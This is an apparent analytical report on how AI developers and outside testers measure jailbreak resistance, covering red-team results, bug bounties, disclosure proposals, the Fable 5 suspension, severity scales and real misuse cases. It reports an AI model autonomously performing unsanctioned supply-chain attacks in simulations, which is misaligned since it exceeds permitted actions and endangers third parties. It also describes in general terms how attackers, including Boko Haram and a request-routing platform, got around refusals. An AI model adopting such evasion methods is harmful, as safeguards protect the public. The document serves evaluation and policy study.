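For *r* = 3, the chance that two equally protected models differ by at least that factor is one half, so a rise from two hours to six is hardly evidence of progress. For *r* = 10 the chance is 18 per cent, and for *r* = 42, the ratio of seven hours to 10 minutes, it is about 5 per cent. AISI's increase is therefore hard to explain by luck alone. However, AISI chose this pair of models to illustrate progress, and picking a striking pair from a larger number of tests makes a large ratio more likely. The better evidence of progress is that the public attack worked on one model, while the other required a new attack.

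The hours needed to find a jailbreak also don't measure how easily other people can reuse it. The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating system sensibly scores ease of discovery and ease of deployment separately, according to Tom's Hardware. A jailbreak that took experts a week to find but that anyone can paste into a chat window would score low on discovery and high on deployment, and only the deployment score matters once the jailbreak is published.

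### What OpenAI's system cards report

Developers publish some of their own safeguard tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's first model to reach Critical, the highest level on its cyber capability scale. The table compares the model's tests with those of GPT-5.6.

| Model and test | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
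| GPT-5.6, private red teams | Four organisations, over a month | Unstated number of findings, all fixed before launch |
| GPT-5.6, AISI | Several rounds | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |
| GPT-5.6, automated search | Over 700,000 chip-hours | Best attack's success rate cut from 10% to 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, private red teams | Four organisations, duration unstated | No jailbreak met OpenAI's criteria |
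| GPT-6 Astra, automated search | At least 200,000 chip-hours | New jailbreaks for developing cyberattacks, followed by fixes |

OpenAI reports how many organisations took part, but not how many people or how many hours they worked, so readers can't calculate the private teams' time to first jailbreak. It reports computing more precisely, in hours on Nvidia's A100 chip. One such chip would take about 80 years to run 700,000 hours. The two models' totals are not comparable, because the Astra figure covers only part of the search and because OpenAI says its attack programs had become more efficient.

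In an automated test of GPT-5.6, OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak its search had found and tried it on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the attack barely reduced its capability. With the safeguards on, the attacker solved 10.0 per cent, which fell to zero after further fixes. That result is reassuring about this jailbreak but implies little about others, and AISI found different ones.

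Astra's safeguards are probably stronger than GPT-5.6's, but the change from some findings to none in the private teams' results overstates the difference, because OpenAI also changed how it counted findings. For GPT-5.6, an attack qualified for closer study if it produced prohibited output on several examples. For Astra, OpenAI first asked whether an attack gained access to prohibited help, then whether the model could still do the relevant work well. An attack that badly degraded the model could therefore count as a finding for GPT-5.6 but not for Astra. The testers' access may have changed too. Those who attacked GPT-5.6 could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, whereas OpenAI mentions only feedback on blocking decisions for the private teams that attacked Astra.

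Astra's scores on OpenAI's static test also need careful interpretation. Without its outer safeguards, Astra refused 97.3 per cent of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 per cent. However, OpenAI had used attack programs to write prompts that would beat its earlier models, so those models were likely to score low. A fairer comparison would include attacks developed against Astra. OpenAI partly addresses this concern by taking half the prompts from an attack program that it had not used in Astra's training.

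OpenAI also ran an adaptive test made up of whole conversations. Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts, which is a demanding standard because small chances of failure add up over many attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessors. A curve of Astra's success rate against the number of attempts is in some ways more useful than a single time to first jailbreak, because it shows how quickly protection declines as the attacker persists.

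SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found smaller gains when it sent harmful and harmless requests to the protected version of each model. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in six still got through. Astra also allowed 95.3 per cent of the harmless requests, down from 99 per cent. SecureBio's list of requests to refuse may not match OpenAI's rules, and the group had noted in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers varied considerably in how risky they were.

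OpenAI does not mention the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in its account of jailbreak testing for Astra. In September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the target relies on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra did this on its own initiative, so the finding is not evidence about how easily a user could jailbreak the model.

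### How GPT-5.6 Sol both resisted and failed

In July 2026 two reports on GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to contradict each other. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* announced that FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak in any domain, including cyberattacks. OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 family, published about three weeks earlier, said that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing. Some worked on long tasks in which the model searched for vulnerabilities and developed exploits.

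The two findings are compatible. FAR.AI's result implies that universal jailbreaks are rare among combinations of known techniques, whereas AISI asked whether skilled people could find at least one universal jailbreak of any kind. A skilled attacker can still break a system that has very few weaknesses, even if none of the combinations on FAR.AI's list exploits them.

AISI's testers also had much better information than FAR.AI, which saw only what any customer would see. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and the classifiers' labels for each message. When an attack failed, they could find out why and change the part that had caused the block.

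The targets probably differed as well. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI had reported before the launch, so FAR.AI most likely tested a system with those fixes. This can't be the whole explanation, because AISI expects further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks. The tasks also differed. FAR.AI graded written answers, while AISI also tested long sequences of actions. An attack may fail to extract a harmful explanation and still get an agent to do harmful work in small steps.

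OpenAI's own figures make AISI's success in the cyber domain less surprising. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of high-risk biology material but only 80.6 per cent of high-risk cyber material. OpenAI had made the cyber safeguards much stricter, and says they block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. It acknowledges that this obstructs some legitimate users, and lets them retry on a less capable model.

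Judging by both results, someone who combines known techniques at random will probably fail to get past GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, while a skilled team with inside information will probably succeed within hours. Most serious attackers have skill but no inside information about the safeguards, and neither test shows how long they would need. AISI or a private red team could find out by attacking the released system with ordinary customer access and reporting how long it took.

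### Whether defences are getting good enough

On an encouraging reading of this record, attacks take more effort than they used to. A public jailbreak got past one leading model's safeguards in 10 minutes, while a successor generation required new work by specialists. Each increase in the effort required rules out some attackers, beginning with those who can only copy what others have posted. A longer search also gives the developer more chances to close the attacker's account. On this view, safeguards can prevent a good deal of harm without being unbreakable.

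The results can be read as discouraging, because every system AISI had tested by December 2025 was broken, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were broken later. Seven hours of work would hardly deter a group that is prepared to spend months on a weapon, and only one member has to do it. Davies says that AISI's own attack methods have become more sophisticated each time defences have, and that the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. AISI reported in February 2026 that automated adaptive searches had also broken well-defended systems.

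People who hold these views mostly accept the same facts but disagree about whether to judge protection by how much it has improved or by whether it is sufficient. OpenAI's stated aim is a reasonable test of sufficiency. The company accepts that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model and tries to ensure that finding one takes an attacker "considerable time and effort".

For cyberattacks, OpenAI has not shown that GPT-5.6 meets this aim. An outsider would need more effort than its testers, who had inside information, but specialists could often develop jailbreaks within hours, which leaves a large gap to close. The evidence for biology is better. Even in 2025, AISI needed hours of expert work to break the best-protected models, and FAR.AI's random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four companies' newest models. But the attackers who matter most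 in biology may also be the most patient, and a few hours of expert work is still a small obstacle for someone seeking help with a weapon that could kill thousands.

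## Reports from outside researchers and the Fable 5 case

A few specialists on a red team can try only so many ideas, so developers also invite outsiders to report jailbreaks. Some do this through a bug bounty, in which a company pays people who find flaws in its product and report them privately. Software companies have long run bounties for security flaws, but bounties for jailbreaks are newer. Among the leading AI companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to offer them for jailbreaks involving dangerous science.

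### How a jailbreak bounty works

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the rules of a permanent bounty for biology. People apply with a form, and those Anthropic chooses join through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties. After signing a non-disclosure agreement, participants receive a list of harmful biology questions and free access to Anthropic's most advanced model, protected by its current classifiers.

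Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that obtains detailed answers across a wide range of questions. It sets the amount at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric for detail and accuracy. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need Anthropic's consent to reveal the questions, the design of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed.

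OpenAI's bounties began in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, when the company offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions with a single prompt, starting from an empty chat. A month later, for GPT-5, it also required that the prompt not set off its moderation system. Both bounties also offered $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* reduced the list to five biology questions and dropped the second prize. According to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), the company made the scheme permanent in July 2026, beginning with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Its participants also sign an NDA.

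Requiring a jailbreak to work on every question is stricter than FAR.AI's threshold of 75 per cent. If a jailbreak had an 80 per cent chance of working on each question, independently of the others, FAR.AI would probably count it as universal. But it would have only about an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10) of working on all ten of OpenAI's questions in one run, or 33 per cent (0.8^5) if there were five questions. Participants can improve their odds by running a prompt more than once, but a jailbreak that doesn't win the prize could still get answers to most of an attacker's questions.

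### What an unclaimed prize shows

Anthropic has published more about its results than OpenAI, which does not appear to have said how many people took part in its bounties, how long they worked or whether anyone won. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether a prize went unclaimed because many experts tried and failed or because a few people tried briefly.

| Anthropic's test | Questions | Reported effort | Universal jailbreaks |
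|---|---|---|---|
| Private bounty, reported in early 2025 | Ten, on CBRN weapons | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | None |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | Eight, on chemical weapons | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | One, plus one borderline |
| Later classifiers, reported in January 2026 | Eight, on several kinds of harm | Over 1,700 hours | None |

Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe the private bounty in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prototype of its classifiers, invited 405 people to try to jailbreak it, and offered up to $15,000. To win, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody managed this. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, nobody got past six questions.

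One report seemed to succeed because a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the surrounding software, not the classifiers, but an attacker could exploit a flaw in either.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the same work, counts a participant as active after at least 15 queries and three blocks. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. That is roughly 26 hours per active participant, so the "thousands of hours" are the combined total for many people who each tried for a few days.

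The public demonstration lasted a week. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because its inventor had to supply parts of an answer. The company added cash prizes on the third day and paid the four winners $55,000. The prizes may have helped, but participants had also had more time to learn how the classifiers behaved.

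Anthropic points out that the demonstration favoured attackers in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could fix them and investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered blocks. However, the grader, a language model, refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent of those for one question. Most participants submitted again.

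The unclaimed bounty and the broken demonstration look like opposite results, but both could have come from equally strong classifiers. Suppose participants find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the demonstration. The chance that nobody finds one in *T* hours is then:

e^(−*T* / 3,700)

The private bounty would have had a 44 per cent chance of going unclaimed over 3,000 hours even if its classifiers were no better than the demonstration's.

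The same caution applies to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a later test of newer classifiers with a similar rule for success. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that participants made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found no universal jailbreak. On the assumption above, there was a 63 per cent chance of that outcome even with no improvement since the demonstration. These percentages are rough because the rate rests on a single success, but they show that one unclaimed prize is weak evidence of improvement.

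An unclaimed prize makes it unlikely that experienced people could find a universal jailbreak for the model in a few days. It is much weaker evidence about what specialists could do, since AISI's testers have broken well-protected systems within hours. It is no evidence about people who didn't take part because they disliked the terms or hoped to earn more by selling a jailbreak to criminals.

### Complaints about the reporting system

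In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026), Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argued that outsiders still lack a safe and reliable way to report what they find. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS Research, has reported jailbreaks himself. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments and might gain work from the proposed changes.

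Many companies have no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability reporting schemes they have. SpaceXAI refers people to an email address. Barton-Cooper says he wrote to that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, included evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

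Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say, with slight overstatement, that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a CBRN jailbreak. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its ordinary security bounty, but the policy gives an email address for reporting them. The address is a poor substitute for a bounty because it doesn't guarantee a reply or payment. Researchers may also fear legal trouble, since looking for harmful answers without permission can break a company's terms of use.

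Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to the confidentiality terms. In ordinary computer security, researchers traditionally kept quiet for a few months while the company repaired a flaw, and then published. The AI companies' NDAs have no end date. They may also prevent a participant from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness, although the pair describe the law on this as ambiguous.

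Finally, companies grade the severity of jailbreaks that embarrass them. They like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate a finding as minor, and outsiders usually can't see the rubric. Gleave reports that companies dispute severity and set their own timetables for repairs even with FAR.AI, which has contacts at most of them. The two writers also suspect that some companies ignore reports because a written record could help someone sue them. They cite legal scholars and lobbying over liability, but no case in which a company ignored a report for that reason.

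### Why developers want secrecy

The best argument for confidentiality is that publishing a CBRN jailbreak before the developer has blocked it would let anyone use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree, and object mainly to NDAs that continue after the jailbreak is blocked.

Some caution is justified even then. A software patch usually removes the flaw, but a new classifier may block one version of a jailbreak and miss a reworded one. The technique may also work on other models, including open-weight models that nobody can repair. To allow for this, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs still cover full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. That seems a fair compromise, since it would tell the public that a safeguard had failed without revealing how to bypass it.

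Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong remedy for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the company as saying that a fix "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and report that it relies on feedback tools inside its products. Google has a point, because blocking jailbreaks one at a time can leave the underlying weakness in place. But a company can't correct a weakness it hasn't heard about, and some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools, they found that a user could mark an answer as unsafe, but could not explain the technique that produced it or find out whether anyone had read the report.

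### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to improve their own programmes first, by publishing their rubrics, allowing appeals to an independent expert and accepting reports on all serious harms throughout the year. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse.

The clearinghouse would check a researcher's identity, and the researcher would then submit each jailbreak once. Staff and outside specialists would grade it on a common rubric, then tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited period to repair their safeguards. After that, the researcher could publish a suitably general account and collect a company-funded bounty. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how severe they were and how long the repairs took. Those figures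 might be the most useful part of the plan for anyone trying to test safeguards regularly, because they would show how well a system was resisting jailbreaks between formal tests.

The model for a jailbreak clearinghouse is the CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute, which has collected reports of software flaws and coordinated repairs across companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers at six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released a free tool called FLARE-AI, which sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if AI companies respond to the reports. A clearinghouse for CBRN jailbreaks would also need much better security than most non-profits have, because its files would be valuable to the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

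CNAS would give much of this work to the US government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce the attacks, try them on other companies' models, judge their severity and decide when the public could be told. Government staff can consult weapons experts with access to classified information, which may be hard for a non-profit. But researchers in other countries might be less willing to report to an intelligence agency.

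CNAS published the proposal on 26 June 2026, while one of the world's most capable AI models was offline because of a disputed jailbreak.

### How a jailbreak took Fable 5 offline

The dispute concerned cyberattacks, not CBRN weapons. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strict safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

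According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report within days.

On 12 June, ten days after an executive order on AI security, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS says the government had never used such powers to restrict an AI model, and that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

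Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### Which claims have outside support

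Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, but there is disagreement about how much this would have helped an attacker. CNAS reports that the administration described the finding as a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called it potentially narrow and said at first that it had received only verbal evidence. Both descriptions can be true, because a credible partner can report a narrow jailbreak.

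Anthropic later made the stronger claim that many weaker models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also said that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models.

No outside tester appears to have published a check of this comparison, and Anthropic does not explain how it ran the tests. The method matters because a model finds a known flaw more easily if the tester points it to the right code. The comparison also covers only the examples in Amazon's report. Someone who kept using the technique might have found vulnerabilities that weaker models could not find, although Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capability.

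The 99 per cent figure also comes from Anthropic. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, published in Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, says that CAISI independently verified it. Anthropic says only that CAISI tested both sets of safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it does not mention the figure. Even a verified rate for one technique would not show how well the classifier handles variations on that technique.

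Independent evidence on the general strength of Fable 5's safeguards is mixed. FAR.AI's July test of 1,500 known combinations found no universal jailbreak. But CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, says that AISI developed a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, so it presumably considers AISI's too limited to qualify. Based on CNAS's description, AISI's finding may have been more serious than the Amazon finding that led to the ban.

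The government may have been reasonable to act on a credible warning before anyone could check it, and Anthropic may also be right that the danger was small. To settle the matter, an independent team would have to give the same tasks to Fable 5 and weaker models under the same conditions.

### The cost to ordinary users

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a safety margin. When the margin is wide, a jailbreak that shifts the classifier's judgement slightly will usually unlock only something harmless. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

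Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but has not published how much more often. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, so the user gets a weaker model's answer instead of none. Resilient Cyber's article reports that this happened during a search for research on jailbreaks with Fable 5.

Anthropic has since relaxed its safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the next version, Fable 5.1, blocks 60 per cent fewer harmless cybersecurity requests. Part of that reduction comes from a rule change that lets users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them.

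Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities, which was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. The change fits Anthropic's view that the behaviour was a borderline case, although Anthropic made that judgement itself. It also complicates repeating the same test on successive models, because a tester who still counted vulnerability finding as a bypass would record a safeguard failure when Fable 5.1 did something it is allowed to do.

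The case also led Anthropic to open a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which anyone can join without an NDA. Participants are unpaid, but they may tell other affected companies what they find and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast this with the closed biology bounty and attribute the difference to government pressure. The timing supports their explanation. Another plausible reason is that a leaked biology jailbreak would be more dangerous, though that would not explain a ban on discussing jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed.

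### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

The June dispute was hard to resolve partly because companies and governments had no common way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

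The level depends on four scores. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and breadth measures how many targets or kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponisation is higher when turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and less skill with AI models. Discoverability is higher when attackers can obtain the technique more easily.

Two invented examples show how the scoring works. In the first, a researcher spends months on a technique that makes a model find one flaw in one program. The technique takes skilled prompting and many retries, and it saves a novice some work but would not help an expert. The researcher reports it privately. In the second, someone posts text online that anyone can paste in front of a request. With it, the model helps on the first try with almost every kind of cyberattack, and its work is as good as an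 expert's.

| Criterion | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Low | 4, the maximum |
| Breadth | 0 | Highest |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low | Highest |
| Discoverability | 0 | Highest |
| Probable level | CJS-1 | CJS-4 |

Evaluators add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it if the total seems to understate the danger, for example because the developer has no quick fix or because a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. They cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

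The capability gain from the same jailbreak can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a common piece of logging software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

Discoverability can change too. If the inventor of the universal jailbreak had reported it privately, it would have scored zero on that criterion until somebody leaked it. A developer can use the lower score to decide how urgently to respond, but one post online could raise the score overnight.

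The scale would not have settled the argument over the Amazon report. The rating depended on whether weaker models could do everything in the report. If they could, the jailbreak added no capability and was CJS-0; otherwise it belonged higher. The two sides disagreed on this point, so they needed an independent comparison with weaker models more than a scale.

The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating system uses similar criteria, while other schemes emphasise different ones. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, bases 40 per cent of a jailbreak's score on how many companies and models it affects, according to its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The rest depends on how many subjects the jailbreak covers and how dangerous the answers are. CNAS proposes a criterion called depth, which separates jailbreaks that work for one message from those that last through a long conversation or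 a long agent task.

Resilient Cyber doubts that any single score can guide decisions. It compares the draft with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, which many organisations used to decide what to repair first. CVSS does not account for whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or how important the affected system is, and the US government no longer bases its repair deadlines on it. A jailbreak score has a similar gap, because the same jailbreak does far more damage in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

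The newsletter also objects to AI companies owning the scale used to rate their own products. It prefers a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The author is a founding member of that scoring project, but the objection is still a good one and matches Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about companies that grade themselves.

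### Whether the criteria suit CBRN weapons

Anthropic wrote the CJS scale only for cyberattacks. Its discoverability criterion would transfer to CBRN almost unchanged, since a public jailbreak is more dangerous than a secret one in any subject. The other criteria would need more adaptation.

Capability gain is the right thing to measure, but this is much harder for weapons than for software exploits. Testers can run an exploit on their own computer to see whether it works, but they can't build a pathogen to check a model's instructions. They must rely on indirect evidence, such as the trials with novices.

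The Log4Shell reasoning is also less reassuring in biology. A well-known software flaw is less dangerous partly because defenders have had time to repair it, but public knowledge about a pathogen does not make people immune to it. A CBRN jailbreak that yields only information already available from an open-weight model may add little danger by itself, and a developer might reasonably repair it after other jailbreaks, but a score of zero would not mean that the information was safe.

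Breadth would need a new definition for CBRN. In cyberattacks, a broad jailbreak lets someone hit more targets or use more methods. A weapons project has many stages, so breadth would need to measure how many of them the jailbreak covers. A novice would need help with most stages, but a trained group might be stuck on just one, and a jailbreak that got it past that stage could be extremely serious while scoring close to zero for breadth. Evaluators could raise the jailbreak's level under the draft's discretionary rule, but such cases may be too important to leave to discretion.

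Ease of weaponisation is the CJS criterion that fits CBRN weapons worst. It measures how much skill with AI models an attacker needs, because the model's output may already be a working attack. An attacker seeking a biological or chemical weapon still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, so a jailbreak that works on the first try could get a high score even though nobody who used it would be close to having a weapon. A CBRN scale would need a separate score for the remaining physical work, and that score should differ between the four domains.

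CNAS's criteria are easier to extend because they are not limited to cyberattacks. One of them, "unlocks," rates the danger of what the jailbreak obtains, ranging from information that is already available to capabilities that could cause severe harm and are otherwise out of reach. But CNAS does not say how to assign those ratings, and companies would struggle to agree on them in public. Anthropic can publish a list of prohibited cyber tasks and a worked example about Log4Shell. Readers of an equally detailed rubric for biological weapons would learn which information matters most, so experts would probably have to keep part of it secret, and outsiders would again have to trust the graders.

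## Misuse seen in deployed systems

Developers also learn about their safeguards from what customers do after release. In a few publicly known cases, people obtained help they should not have received. These cases show how real users behave, which testers otherwise have to guess, but they are poor evidence of how often safeguards fail.

### How a developer notices misuse

The first sign of misuse is often a message that a safety classifier flags or blocks. Staff may also notice a pattern across accounts, such as many new accounts logging in through the same servers. Other companies, researchers and governments send tips, and some cases emerge only after an attack. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that investigators found the man behind the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion of January 2025 had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives.

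Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous. In May 2026, a classifier blocked every exchange about the application, which a safeguard test would have recorded as a success. Anthropic's staff still investigated, partly because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute.

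One platform gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform disguised its users' location and used a service that kept no record of their conversations. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the authorities and the other AI companies affected, but the operator regained access within days. The operator then wrote an automated test that sent forbidden requests through the platform and failed if any of them reached Claude instead of a more permissive model.

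Anthropic says it uses findings about misuse to strengthen its safeguards, but gives few details. To turn a case of misuse into a test, evaluators would first remove anything that identifies the user and work out which weakness let the request through. They would then write new requests that exploit the same weakness, because a repaired system will probably block the original wording. They would also need harmless requests on the same subject to check the repair doesn't block those too.

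### ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model in the summer of 2025. According to Digital Trends, experts in biology and terrorism later read some of the conversations and judged some of the information "dangerously accurate". OpenAI banned accounts involved in the conversations.

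Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, writes that OpenAI told the newspaper most of the queries concerned poisons, which usually threaten far fewer people than a biological weapon. Pearl also notes that the newspaper did not fully explain how the conversations came to light. "Hundreds" refers to the people who asked, and nobody appears to have published how many got a useful answer.

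The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. According to the Romanian article *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, the Journal could not establish whether the users were seriously seeking weapons or testing the chatbot's limits. But one user who received a detailed answer about the poison ricin then referred to killing their own parents.

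OpenAI did not report these users to the police. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* explains that US law generally does not require it to, and that OpenAI says it reports conversations when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm. A ban alone does little to stop someone who can open another account or use another company's chatbot.

The press summaries don't say that these users needed a jailbreak. If ChatGPT simply answered them, a test using only elaborate attacks would have missed the problem, so testers should also send plainly worded harmful requests. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* reports OpenAI's claim that its safeguards are now "significantly stronger". That is plausible, since many of the conversations may be a year old, but the Journal's findings cannot confirm it.

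### How Boko Haram dealt with refusals

Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, has studied Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria that trained its members to get past AI models' refusals. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes her 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. They said the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons and improve explosive devices. Both of its main factions set up units that managed the AI accounts and answered commanders' questions.

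The former members said that the tools sometimes refused. Foreign jihadists had taught selected users how to jailbreak them, and these users could ask their trainers for help after a refusal. If a company blocked an account, they moved to another. Refusals therefore took some effort to get around but seldom ended the attempt. In Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, one former fighter claimed, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on", which sounds like a boast.

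Juelich's evidence comes mainly from interviews. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* notes that her 93-page report contains no company records or forensic evidence. Former members may exaggerate, and commanders restricted access to the tools, so some interviewees may have known about them only second-hand. Juelich says she cannot determine whether AI made the group more capable.

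The interviews also concern older safeguards. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees were last involved with the group in 2024, although HSToday describes training sessions that continued into 2025. Still, many former members gave similar accounts, which is fairly good evidence that the group tried to get past safeguards and sometimes succeeded. Its requests were about conventional weapons. Some interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the study did not find that the group had used AI to pursue them.

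### Biological cases in Anthropic's threat report

Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In all five of its biological cases, the users got around the rules on where Claude is available. That does not mean they also got past the biology safeguards.

In the second case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research can help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, but can also show someone how to create one. The researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic judges that Claude gave limited, mostly clerical help.

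Anthropic takes this as evidence that its safeguards work, and they probably did reduce the help the researcher received. But the researcher still got weeks of assistance on a subject that Anthropic considers too dangerous for its better models. Anthropic also made the estimate of limited uplift itself.

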